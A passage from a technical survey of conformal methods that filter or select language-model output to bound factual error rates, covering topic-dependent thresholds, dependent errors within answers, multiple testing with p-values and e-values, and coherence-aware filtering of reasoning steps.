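| Topic | One threshold | Prompt-dependent threshold | Separate threshold for each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 34.9% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| Events | 26.0% | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Biographies | 24.6% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
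| Landmarks | 20.2% | 20.7% | 19.5% |
| Inventions | 13.9% | 19.9% | 20.7% |
| Books | 14.0% | 19.0% | 19.2% |
| Cities | 13.9% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Movies | 12.3% | 20.0% | 19.9% |

With one threshold, answers about artworks contained errors almost three times as often as answers about movies. The prompt-dependent method nearly removed the difference without being given the topic. Separate thresholds for each topic came slightly closer to the target, so they are the better choice when the topics are known and each has a few hundred labels. The method of Cherian and colleagues, which also used the topics, was a little stricter than necessary, with error rates between 17% and 19%.

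The prompt-dependent method is less steady than its averages suggest. For a given topic, its error rate had a standard deviation of about 6 points across splits, compared with 4 for the single threshold, so a company that calibrates once could still be well off target on some topics. Adapting to the prompt also saved little text overall, since the filter removed about 81% of Gemma's correct claims with either method. It removed more claims about artworks and fewer about movies.

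#### At least one correct answer

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) adapts the regression of Gibbs and colleagues to a different guarantee. The system samples several answers to a question and shows a set of them that should contain at least one correct answer, though the others may be wrong. Hard questions therefore get a looser threshold, whereas a claim filter would give them a stricter one.

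A separate checking model rated the sampled answers, and problems with lower ratings counted as more difficult. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B gave five answers per problem, and the target was for 95% of the answer sets to include a correct one. A single threshold achieved 95.1% overall but only 79.9% in the worst of five difficulty groups. The feature-dependent threshold, with a small safety margin, raised the worst group to 88.8%, still well short of the target, with sets of about the same size. The regression used a quadratic function of difficulty rather than the five groups, so the theorem doesn't guarantee 95% for each group. The lowest of five noisy rates also tends to be below the true rate.

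On TriviaQA, with a 75% target, the same version raised the worst group's rate from 56.7% to 74.6%. A variant that ends the set after its best answer showed fewer answers, but its overall rate was 72.7%, below the target. The safety margin gives a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, but this guarantee again applies to the average over all questions, not to each group.

### When the promise itself varies

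All these methods keep the same target for every group and remove more text where the model is weak. Cherian and colleagues' adaptive method, described earlier, instead lowers the guaranteed probability for some questions, to 63% in the shingles example.

To choose the probability, the researchers first found, for each held-out answer, the smallest α at which at least 70% of its claims survived. They then trained a regression to predict this α from features such as question length and average claim score. They set its predictions high enough for about 85% of answers to keep the required share of claims. They also restricted α to between 0.1 and 0.5, so the system can never state a probability below 50%.

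A stated probability is useful only if it is accurate, so the threshold's features must include the stated probability itself. In a simulation without that feature, stated and actual probabilities were unrelated, although their averages agreed. With a feature for each combination of topic and probability range, the method guarantees that

P(no false claim, given range I and topic G) = average stated probability, given I and G.

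(The paper's introduction has α where this formula should have 1 − α.) Such a list of features quickly becomes long, which slows the computation and can reduce retention. The medical experiment had features for the data source and for the probability range, but not for their combinations. Its guarantee therefore applied to the answers marked 70–75% as a group, and to the answers from any one source as a group, but not to the smaller group of answers from one source that were marked 70–75%.

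Liu and Wu remark that guarantees below about 80% are often too weak to be useful, which lends some support to Noh and colleagues' objection to varying guarantees. One point in favour of the adaptive method is that a fixed 90% guarantee doesn't make the model any better at answering the shingles question.

Suppose an answer has a 63% chance of containing no false claims, and the only choice is to show all of it or none. Under Chow's rule, showing it is justified only if an answer with an error does less than 1.7 times (0.63/0.37) as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may be true of background reading, but hardly of a drug dose. Readers also can't tell from the 63% figure which sentence to doubt.

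A clinic that considered 63% too low could restrict α to between 0.1 and 0.2. The filter would then remove more than 30% of the claims wherever that was necessary to reach 80%. Cherian and colleagues suggest stricter levels for high-stakes prompts, although in their experiments they chose the level only to preserve text.

Their biographies show how weak the guarantee can become. When they required no false claims and still wanted to keep most of the text, the method could rarely guarantee this with a probability above 50%. The probabilities also tended to be lowest for obscure people, so an adaptive guarantee doesn't make these people's biographies as reliable as everyone else's. It does let readers see the difference, which an average error rate of 10% over all questions would hide.

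## Errors that occur together in one answer

If a model confuses Ruth Aldane with another botanist of the same name, it may get her birthplace, university and medal all wrong. Statisticians call such errors dependent. A detector usually scores each claim separately, so its scores contain no information about which errors tend to occur together.

### What separate scores leave open

Aldane's first two claims have scores of 0.97 and 0.92. If these scores are true probabilities and the errors are independent, both claims are true with probability 0.892. If the errors are dependent, that probability can be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.92, by the limits in the earlier table. The two scores are therefore not enough to decide whether a system that must show error-free text 90% of the time can show both claims.

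Even slight dependence between the errors can change the decision. Suppose the model confuses Aldane with someone else with probability c, which makes both claims false, and the errors are otherwise independent. The probability that both claims are true is then 0.892/(1 − c), which exceeds 0.90 once c is above about 0.8% and is 0.911 at c = 2%. Detecting such a rare confusion would take hundreds of labelled answers.

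For m claims with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the limits are

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ,

with zero as the lower limit if the sum is above 1. Twenty claims at 0.95 each could all be true with any probability from 0 to 0.95, and independence gives 0.36. A cautious system could rely on the lower limit and show claims only while their error probabilities add up to at most 10%. This is safe under any dependence if the scores are calibrated, but it would show only two of the 20 claims.

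### The answer as the unit of calibration

Conformal filters avoid the problem by recording one number for each calibration answer, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. That number can change if the model confuses two people, but the ranking argument depends only on comparisons between different answers, so the claims within an answer can be related in any way. If the model tends to get everything about a person right or everything wrong, the calibration answers show the same pattern and the threshold reflects it.

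This protection disappears if someone labels 20 claims in each of 50 answers and treats the 1,000 labels as independent. In the extreme case, the claims in an answer are all true, or all false with the same score. Suppose the user wants at most 1% of claims to be both false and shown. Ranking the 1,000 pooled claims sets the threshold at the 991st smallest number, which belongs to the answer with the highest number. A new answer exceeds that threshold with probability 1/51, so the error rate is about 2%, twice the target. If whole answers were ranked instead, the system would show no claims, because a 1% target needs at least 99 answers.

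Real dependence is weaker, and the correlation ρ between the labels of two claims in the same answer measures it. If each answer has m claims, the variance of the average label is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the labels were independent. With 20 claims per answer and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The average of the 1,000 labels is therefore about as precise as the average of 1,000/4.8, or 208, independent ones.

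At an error rate of 10%, the standard error is then 2.1 percentage points instead of 0.9. A test that assumes independence and allows a 10% chance of wrongly certifying a threshold would certify a borderline one about 28% of the time.

Labelling more claims in the same answers hardly helps. At this correlation, 50 answers are never worth more than 250 independent claims, however long they are. Labelling five claims from each of 200 answers also takes 1,000 labels, but those labels are worth 556 independent claims. Labelling only a few claims per answer works for the error rate of single claims. For the any-error rate, the labeller has to find the highest-scoring false claim in each answer, so a random selection of claims isn't enough.

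### Multiplying scores: MACI

MACI (Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference), the multi-model filter of Noh and colleagues described earlier, shows claims until the running product of their scores falls below a cut-off. When errors occur together, that product can be far below the actual probability that all the claims shown are true.

Setting the cut-off from whole answers corrects for errors that occur together. Suppose every answer has 20 claims that each score 0.95, and the target is an error in at most 10% of answers. If the errors are independent, the calibrated cut-off leaves two claims. If instead 5% of answers are entirely false and the rest entirely true, the method lowers the cut-off to zero and shows every claim, and 5% of answers contain an error. The product of all 20 scores is 0.36 in both cases. In the second case this badly underestimates the 95% chance that an answer is entirely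 true, but the guarantee still holds.

The filter still has to use one cut-off for many answers, though. If errors occur together in biographies but not in medical answers, the product doesn't reflect the difference, and the filter probably removes more from the biographies than it needs to.

Noh and colleagues prove the same limits on the any-error rate as for a single threshold. To avoid being stricter than necessary, the rule chooses at random whether to add one more claim. With a cut-off of 0.90, Aldane's first claim gives a product of 0.97 and the first two give 0.892. The filter always shows the first and adds the second with probability (0.97 − 0.90)/(0.97 − 0.892), or about 90%. The filter may therefore show different claims if it is run twice on the same answer.

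The proof doesn't need independence within an answer, but the analysis of how much text survives does. It assumes that the truth labels are independent given the question and the claims, so that the product rule keeps as many claims as possible at a given target. Another theorem shows that with imperfect scores, retention differs from the ideal by at most C · V^(β/(β + 2)), where V is the mean squared difference between the scores and the true probabilities, C is a constant, and β is larger when fewer claims lie near the threshold. With β = 1, cutting V to an eighth halves this bound. However, this theorem covers a simpler filter that compares each claim with a fixed threshold, so it supports improving scores in general more than it explains how MACI performs.

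To get better scores, Noh and colleagues had three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3) estimate how likely each claim was to be true, and took a weighted average of their estimates. They chose the weights to accept as few false claims as possible while keeping a set share of the true ones.

They tested MACI on 2,000 answers from each of three collections. The answers contained 33,833 medical claims from MedLFQA; 53,804 claims from WikiBio, a set of biographies; and 11,538 from ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists who also checked the answers. Older models, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had written the answers. Each of the 30 trials used 1,500 answers to set the weights and cut-offs and 500 for testing. The baselines were Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold and the question-dependent threshold of Cherian and colleagues, with α fixed. The table shows the average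 share of claims each method kept.

| Collection and target any-error rate | Single threshold | Question-dependent threshold | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA, 20% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| MedLFQA, 10% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| MedLFQA, 5% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| WikiBio, 20% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| WikiBio, 10% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| WikiBio, 5% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

For every result in this table, the share of answers with at least one error was within about two percentage points of its target. On ExpertQA, MACI kept 45% of claims at the 20% target, while the two baselines kept 13% and 18%. At the 5% target, MACI kept only 10%, fewer than either baseline, but the baselines missed the target, with errors in 9% and 15% of answers.

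The baselines compared with MACI look weak, given that Cherian and colleagues kept 39% of MedLFQA claims at the 10% target with their improved score. The samples and scores differ, but MACI's lead over a well-tuned alternative is probably smaller than it is in the table.

In another test, all the methods used the same score, based on repeated answers. Noh and colleagues divided the MedLFQA answers into three groups by signs of risk in the text, such as length and words like "always". At the 10% target, MACI kept 36–49% of claims, depending on the group, and the question-dependent threshold kept 22–41%. Using the three models' scores instead raised MACI's range only to 41–52%. Most of MACI's advantage over the question-dependent threshold therefore came from the product rule and the separate cut-off for each group.

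Noh and colleagues also showed the checking models all the claims in an answer at once. The share of claims kept barely changed, and they take this as a sign that treating claims as independent works well enough. But the models still gave one score per claim, and the filter still multiplied the scores. The experiment therefore shows that seeing the other claims didn't improve the scores, but it doesn't establish how often errors coincide. Averaging the scores instead of multiplying them kept as many claims in two of the three groups, and 36% instead of 41% in the third, so the method's success seems to owe little to the independence formula.

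The tested rule may also differ from the one in the theory. The paper's appendix describes code that multiplies the chances of error, 1 − p, starting from the least confident claim. The guarantee can hold for that rule too, but the retention analysis is about the product of the scores themselves.

### Testing each claim

A user may prefer to limit the expected share of an answer's claims that are false. *IntroConformal* and *Conformal Policy Control* compute this share once for each answer, so dependence between claims in the same answer doesn't affect their guarantees either. The other approach is multiple testing, which shows a claim only if a test rejects the hypothesis that it is false.

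The test needs a p-value for each claim. With n labelled calibration claims, it is

p = (1 + number of false calibration claims that score at least as high)/(n + 1).

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and shows the claims with the k smallest p-values. The table uses a target of α = 10% and invented p-values for Aldane's claims. The last column is for a stricter procedure.

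| Claim | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldane was a botanist | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Aldane was born in Leeds | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| Aldane was born in 1871 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Aldane taught at the University of Edinburgh | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Aldane won the Linnean Medal | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.044 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects the first three claims to show. About 5% of all claims are false and score at least as high as the birth year, so we expect about 0.25 such errors among five claims. If the system shows three claims, the estimated false share is 0.25/3, or about 8.3%.

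The original proof required independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the proof to a kind of positive dependence in which, roughly, a higher p-value for one false claim never makes high p-values for the other claims less likely. Under arbitrary dependence, the false share can exceed the target by a factor of up to about log K for K hypotheses, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025).

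The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction prevents this by dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For five claims the divisor is 2.28, and the system no longer shows the birth year. For 20 claims the divisor is 3.6, which lowers a 10% target to 2.8%. The system may then withhold many true claims to guard against a kind of dependence that may not occur.

### Many answers, one calibration set

In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) used Benjamini–Hochberg to pick trustworthy outputs from a batch, where each output is a whole answer or report. They call an output aligned if it meets a criterion chosen in advance, such as agreement with an expert's version.

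1. Split the labelled outputs into a training set and a calibration set.
2. On the training set, fit a small classifier that combines several detector scores into a prediction of whether an output is aligned.
3. Compute a p-value for each new output by the formula above, with outputs in place of claims.
4. Apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the whole batch and show the selected outputs unchanged.

Suppose there are 499 calibration outputs and 500 new ones, and 19 unaligned calibration outputs and 200 new outputs score above some threshold. The estimated share of those 200 new outputs that are unaligned is (1 + 19)/200, or 10%, so the threshold just meets a 10% target.

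*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) points out that the p-values are dependent because they use the same calibration data. If that data contains several high-scoring mistakes, every p-value goes up. Jin and Candès showed in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) that this dependence is close enough to positive dependence for Benjamini–Hochberg to keep its limit on the false discovery rate without a correction.

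The meaning of the limit depends on batch size. For a single output, the procedure shows it if p ≤ α, which limits joint error. In a large batch, the false share is close to the selective error. The two still differ if the system often selects nothing, because an empty selection counts as a false share of zero. For example, if every output is wrong, a system that selects something in one batch out of ten has an expected false share of 10% and a selective error of 100%.

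Gui and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 TriviaQA questions. Llama 2 13B, an older open model, got about a quarter of the questions wrong. When the target was at most 5% false answers among those selected, the method selected up to half of the model's correct answers. OPT-13B got about half the questions wrong, and the method selected almost none of its answers at the same target. The average share of false answers stayed within the target even with only 100 labelled answers, 30 of them used for calibration, although results were steadier with more labels.

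Showing every answer for which the models stated a confidence above 1 − α exceeded the error limit and found fewer correct answers. The most useful single scores measured how many words 20 sampled answers had in common.

On TriviaQA, answers were judged by word overlap, so "Kit Kat Klub" was marked wrong because the reference answer was "KitKat". Gui and colleagues also selected computer-written reports on chest X-rays, and there the criterion was too lenient. A report counted as aligned if it matched a radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings, so a selected report could be wrong about two of them.

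The theorem requires each new output to be exchangeable with the calibration outputs even when we know all the other new outputs. Answers to unrelated questions can satisfy this, but claims from one answer generally can't. If we know that four claims about Aldane describe somebody else, the fifth is more likely to be wrong than a typical claim.

### E-values for claims in the same answer

*Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (Lee and Ren, 2025) studies data that come in groups, such as patients in hospitals. Claims are grouped within answers in the same way. In an artificial case where each group has two members with either equal or mirror-image values, Benjamini–Hochberg had targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, but the shares of false selections were 12.1%, 26.0% and 40.1%. In the paper's more ordinary simulations, Benjamini–Hochberg mostly stayed within its targets, but no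 theorem guarantees this for grouped data.

Their solution uses e-values, which are non-negative and average at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapted Benjamini–Hochberg to them. The resulting procedure, e-BH, sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk), and shows the first k claims. With five claims and a 10% target, e-BH shows a single claim only if its e-value is at least 50, and two claims only if both e-values are at least 25.

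The procedure works under any dependence, and the proof, which *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) also goes through, is short. If the system shows k claims, each false one among them adds 1/k to the false share. Its e-value is at least m/(αk), so 1/k is at most αe/m. Adding up over all the false claims, whether the system shows them or not, gives

expected false share ≤ (α/m) · Σ E[eᵢ] ≤ α.

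The proof uses only the average of each e-value, so the e-values can be related in any way. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that the limit holds for any S claims whose e-values are all larger than m/(αS). This property, which p-values lack, could let a system leave out irrelevant claims and keep the guarantee, provided the remaining e-values exceed the higher threshold for the smaller S.

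To construct e-values for claims, Lee and Ren's method draws one claim at random from each of K calibration answers. A new claim that scores above a threshold T gets

e = (K + 1)/(1 + number of drawn claims that are false and score above T),

and a claim below T gets zero. Suppose that K = 999 and that nine of the drawn claims are false and above T. Each new claim above T then has an e-value of 100. In a batch of 200 new claims with a 10% target, the system shows the claims above T only if there are at least 20 of them.

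For each claim, the method sets T using the calibration answers and the other new answers, but not the answer that contains the claim. Leaving that answer out keeps the average e-value at or below 1. It also lets T differ slightly between answers, and if the e-values fall just short of the limit, the system shows nothing. Lee and Ren therefore recommend choosing T for a slightly stricter target, such as 9% instead of 10%.

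Drawing one claim per answer makes the result partly random. A second version uses every calibration claim, weighted so that each answer counts equally. It gives steadier results but selects fewer claims. The number of true claims it selects depends mostly on the number of groups, not on how many observations each contains, so 50 long answers can't replace 200 short ones. In simulations with 200 calibration groups, the version with random draws selected almost as much as Benjamini–Hochberg did, while also protecting against dependence.

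Lee and Ren assume that the size of a group is unrelated to its contents. Language models may well violate this assumption, for instance by writing longer and more accurate answers about famous people, so a developer might need to calibrate long and short answers separately. The limit also applies to the batch as a whole, so if the model has confused Aldane with somebody else, her biography can still be mostly false even though the batch meets the target.

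## Claims that rest on other claims

Most claims in a biography make sense on their own. If a filter removes Ruth Aldane's birth year, the statement about her birthplace is still clear. But a step in a calculation usually relies on earlier steps, so removing one can leave later steps without support, even if every remaining step is true. This problem comes from the logical dependence between claims, unlike errors that occur together because the model confused two people.

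*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH about an investment that grows from $1,000 to $1,225 in three years. The claim-by-claim filter removed the compound interest formula from GPT-4's solution but kept the lines that explain its symbols. The filtered text therefore begins by explaining what A means "in the formula", although no formula appears. Every remaining line is true, so the text still meets the filter's standard.

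### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They call a sequence of claims coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question, and a body of accepted knowledge such as a textbook. The order matters, since a solution has to define a variable before using it.

The definition leaves the labeller to judge what counts as "deduced", because a schoolchild may not follow a step that a mathematician finds obvious. The accepted knowledge also depends on the question. A solution can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not when the question is to prove it. A true and well-supported digression meets the definition, as does an empty text.

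For example, a train leaves at 9:00, covers 180 km at 60 km/h, stops for half an hour, and then covers 100 km at 50 km/h. A model calculates the arrival time but treats the stop as 50 minutes long.

| Step | Steps it uses | Detector score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first part takes 180/60 = 3 hours | none | 0.95 | true |
| 2. The second part takes 100/50 = 2 hours | none | 0.70 | true |
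| 3. The train moves for 3 + 2 = 5 hours | 1 and 2 | 0.90 | true |
| 4. With the stop, the journey takes 5 hours 50 minutes | 3 | 0.55 | false |
| 5. The train arrives at 14:50 | 4 | 0.60 | false |

With a threshold of 0.80, the claim-by-claim filter shows steps 1 and 3. Both are true, but the reader can't tell where the 2 in "3 + 2" comes from.

The method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues avoids such gaps as follows:

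1. A language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) lists which earlier steps each step uses. This gives a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that use it.
2. For each possible cut-off, the method takes the steps that score at least that much and removes any step whose supporting steps, direct or indirect, are not all present.
3. For each calibration answer, it records the highest cut-off at which the remaining text is not coherently factual, or minus infinity if there is none.
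4. The usual ranking rule turns these numbers into a threshold. In a new answer, the method keeps the steps that score above the threshold and again removes the unsupported ones.

Five cut-offs matter for the train problem, one for each score.

| Cut-off | Steps that score enough | Steps left after removing unsupported ones | Coherently factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0.90 | 1, 3 | 1 | yes |
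| 0.70 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 0.60 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 0.55 | all | all | no |

The method records 0.55 for this answer. A user who asks this question sees the first three steps if the final threshold is 0.62, but only the first step if it is 0.75.

The claim-by-claim filter would record 0.60, the score of the highest-scoring false claim, and treat every threshold from there up as safe, including those from 0.70 to 0.90, where its text has the gap. To meet the stricter standard without a graph, it would have to record 0.90, and calibration numbers that high would remove most of the text. With the graph, the number is lower than 0.60, because step 5 can't appear before step 4 does. A stricter standard therefore doesn't have to remove more text.

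The arrow from step 4 to step 5 connects two false claims, and a graph that showed only valid deductions could leave it out. GPT-4o drew such arrows in half of its graphs that contained any false claim. On ten MATH problems, its graphs seemed more useful for filtering than ideal graphs made by hand.

### What the guarantee needs from the graph

The text shown for a new answer fails the standard only if the answer's number is above the threshold. Exchangeability limits the probability of this to α, by the usual ranking argument. This limit does not depend on the quality of the graph, as long as the same procedure builds every graph and the labeller judges the texts that the procedure produces.

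Suppose GPT-4o had missed the arrow from step 2 to step 3. Steps 1 and 3 would then survive together at the 0.90 cut-off, the labeller would notice the gap, and the method would record 0.90 instead of 0.55. Many such mistakes would raise the threshold and remove more text, but the error rate would stay within α. Good graphs are necessary only for the lower limit on the error rate, α − 1/(n + 1).

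All this requires someone to read and judge whole texts. An answer with n steps yields at most n + 1 texts for any one detector, but a new detector can produce different ones, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with n. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore also tried labelling each step instead, which takes less work. The labeller decides whether a step would be true if all the steps it uses in the graph were true. A text passes if it has no unsupported steps and every step has a positive label.

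With these labels, a bad graph can break the guarantee. If the arrow from step 2 to step 3 is missing, the labeller may accept "3 + 2 = 5" as true in itself. The text with the gap then counts as coherent, and the method records a low number. As a result, users can see incoherent text more often than α allows, and nothing in the calibration data would reveal the problem.

On MATH, the error rate stayed within both limits when Rubin-Toles and colleagues set thresholds using the graph-based labels and checked the results against direct human judgements of whole texts. They also examined GPT-4o's first ten graphs, which all met the formal requirements and differed from a hand-made graph by an average of 1.8 edits. With only ten graphs, the true failure rate could still be about a quarter. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, with four valid graphs out of ten and an average of 10.7 edits. Some of its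 graphs were circular, and the researchers replaced those with a chain in which each step uses the one before.

The experiments with Llama's graphs used graph-based labels for testing as well as calibration, so they couldn't detect errors caused by missing arrows. The tests on FELM, a collection of labelled answers to questions on reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge, had the same limitation. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long answers, where a person would most want help.

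### Results on MATH

The MATH experiments reused GPT-4's answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. Before any filtering, 28% of the solutions contained an error. The graph-based filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of the claims at 85% coherent factuality. A variant that averaged each step's score with the median score of the steps that depend on it kept at least 40% of claims even at the strictest targets.

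Judged by the same standard, the claim-by-claim filter missed its targets and kept fewer claims for a given level of coherence. Deleting unsupported steps from its output afterwards made the text coherent, but the extra deletions also removed errors that the calibration hadn't taken into account, so the filter became stricter than the user had asked for. Another simple method assumes that the steps form a chain instead of using the model-drawn graph. It kept less text at most targets on MATH but did better on FELM, where the reasoning is more linear.

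A filter that keeps 80% of the claims may give fewer than 80% of users an answer. At α = 0.10, only 64% of the error-free texts contained a correct final answer, under both the graph-based and the claim-by-claim filter. In one problem about the domain of a function, the claim-by-claim filter removed a simplification but kept the correct answer, 11/2, while the graph-based filter kept the simplification and removed the answer. A student checking the argument would prefer the graph-based filter's text, but someone who only wanted the number would prefer the other.

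The coherent texts seem easier to check. Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o look for errors in pairs of texts, one from each filter. The two texts in a pair differed, but either both contained a false claim or neither did. GPT-4o raised a false alarm on 17% of the coherent texts and 32% of the others, and missed a real error in 2% of the coherent texts and 5% of the others. The researchers left tests with human readers for later work.

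The method produced no usable graphs for biographies. GPT-4o's graphs for FActScore answers made no sense and contained cycles, because facts in a biography, such as a person's birthplace and employer, aren't deduced from one another. Errors in a biography can still occur together, but an arrow from one claim to another is the wrong way to represent that.

### Finishing a filtered solution

A model can try to complete a partial solution. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered text back to the model with the original question and asked it to fill in the rest. They counted the new solution as correct only if all its new claims and reasoning were correct.

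| Target α for the filtered text | Errors before filtering | Errors after completing coherent text | Errors after completing claim-by-claim text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 28% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 28% | 14% | 18.8% |

Both filters gave the model a second attempt, so the second attempt alone can't explain the difference between them. A plausible explanation is that the model has to guess what filled the gaps in the claim-by-claim text and may guess wrong. With only about 50 problems, each error rate has a standard error of four to six percentage points. The difference at the 5% target is probably real, but the smaller ones could be chance.

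The guarantee covers the filtered text but not the completed solutions. At the 5% target, the filtered text contains an error at most 5% of the time on average, but it often ends before reaching an answer. The completed solutions always attempt an answer, but 10% of them were wrong.

### Training the detector through the filter

The detector in these experiments relies on repeated answers, so it penalises correct but unusual methods. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a 12-step solution using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. All 12 steps were correct, but the other answers rarely used these formulas, and the original filter removed every step. A detector trained by Hittesdorf and colleagues kept nine.

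Hittesdorf and colleagues' detector is a weighted sum of up to 30 features, such as a step's position, its connections in the graph and its consistency with the steps it uses. They wanted weights that keep as many true claims as possible after filtering. Gradient descent can't find these directly, because a tiny change in a weight either leaves the filtered text unchanged or removes a whole step. They therefore trained with a smooth approximation of the filter, in which each step is partly present. At test time they put the learned weights into the original filter, so its guarantee still applies.

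They tested this on GPT-5 mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems, which averaged 7.3 steps. With error targets of 1% and 2%, the learned detector removed every step. At 3%, it kept 1.76 steps per problem and the original filter kept 0.73, although the measured error rate was up to half a percentage point above the target. At targets from 5% to 8%, the learned detector met the target and kept 60–105% more steps than the original. On FELM, it met nine of ten targets and kept more than the original at six of those nine.

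An ordinary classifier trained on the same features, without the imitation filter, kept almost nothing at strict targets. Many of the learned features reward well-connected reasoning, so Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that they may work less well on solutions that are neatly organised but wrong.

### Choosing among whole answers

A filter can only remove text, so it can't turn a solution with a bad step into a complete one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write several answers and calibrates which of them the system may show.

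A second model scores each claim on the assumption that all earlier claims in the answer are correct. The product of these scores is the score of the whole answer. If the scores were accurate, the product would be the probability that everything is true, because

P(all true) = P(c₁ true) × P(c₂ true, given c₁ true) × P(c₃ true, given c₁ and c₂ true) × …

Unlike a product of separate scores, this rule holds however the claims depend on each other. In the train problem, the five scores might be 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.55 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.52. Step 5 gets a high score because 14:50 would be right if the journey took 5 hours 50 minutes. The mistake therefore lowers the product only once, whereas the separate scores in the first table multiply to 0.20.

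Real scores are not accurate enough to trust, so Emmenegger and colleagues set the threshold from labelled answers. For each question, the system works as follows:

1. The model writes 20 answers.
2. The system discards those whose product is below the threshold.
3. It draws one response at random from the remaining answers and a ready-made abstention. The abstention has a weight of 0.1, and each answer has a weight of 0.9/20, or 0.045.

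If all 20 answers pass, the system abstains 10% of the time. If ten pass, it abstains 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45) = 18% of the time, and if only one passes, 69%. If none passes, it always abstains.

An abstention counts as no error. If ten answers pass and two of them contain a false claim, the chance of showing an error is 0.09/0.55, or 16%. Raising the threshold can increase this chance when it removes correct answers first. The method therefore uses the highest chance of error at the current threshold or any stricter one, written H̄ᵢ for question i, and chooses the lowest threshold at which

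(H̄₁ + … + H̄ₙ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

This method is conformal risk control with the repair that proved useless for selective error. The repair works here because the chance of error falls to zero when the system discards all 20 answers. In the experiments, the repair made the method only slightly stricter.

The guarantee is exact, on average over calibration sets and questions, if the system in use also draws 20 answers and follows the same steps. If a developer instead keeps generating until an answer passes, Emmenegger and colleagues prove only that the error rate approaches a level no higher than α as the number of answers per calibration question grows. They tested this version with a limit of 50 attempts and, as a worst case, counted every question that reached the limit as an error. The error rate exceeded strict targets when the abstention weight was small, but not when it was 0.1 or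 0.2.

#### Complete answers or more abstentions

Emmenegger and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on 500 MATH problems and 682 biographies, with GPT-4o scoring the claims and GPT-5.4 labelling them. Their sampler and a claim-by-claim filter both met the targets. On MATH, the filter left very many solutions incomplete once the target required at least 60% of responses to be free of errors. The sampler's share of complete solutions fell less, even counting abstentions as incomplete. As the target became stricter, a larger share of the solutions it showed reached the correct final answer.

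GPT-5.4 rated the sampler's biographies more complete and helpful than the filtered ones at strict targets, but the filter did better when the average included abstentions. The sampler's biographies were also slightly less likely to be entirely true. If the model has little information about a person, all 20 biographies may contain mistakes, so choosing among them can't help, but a filter can still keep the correct parts.

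The comparison didn't include the graph-based filter, the obvious baseline for mathematics, so the advantage on MATH is over a method already known to leave gaps.

### Stopping an answer as it grows

Writing 20 full solutions is wasteful if many go wrong at the third step. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, check the reasoning after every step. A small neural network, trained on labelled partial solutions, estimates the risk that the steps so far contain an error. Generation stops when the estimated risk passes a threshold, and the user gets the steps before that point.

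For the train problem, the risk after each of the five steps might be 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.48 and 0.60. The first error comes at step 4, so the method records 0.48 for this calibration answer. It then sets the threshold so that at most a share α of the recorded numbers are at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, the user would see the first three steps.

The proof requires that the risk never fall as the solution grows. The network's estimate can fall, so Wang and colleagues add a fixed penalty for every step. A large enough penalty guarantees that the total keeps rising, but nobody can compute the exact size needed for all possible questions, so the researchers estimate it from the calibration data. On MATH, violations disappeared once the penalty was large enough.

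With a target error rate of 10%, 9.2% of the partial solutions on MATH contained an error, as did 7.9% on GSM8K and 10.1% on a set of general-knowledge questions. The method kept 35%, 27% and 25% of the steps, respectively. These shares aren't comparable to the 80% that the graph-based filter kept on MATH, because Wang and colleagues calibrated only on answers that contained an error, so the many fully correct answers didn't help to meet the target.

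Stopping early also withholds later steps that don't depend on a wrong step, and better calibration can't fix this. If step 1 of the train problem were wrong, the stopping rule would show nothing, while the graph-based filter could still show step 2.

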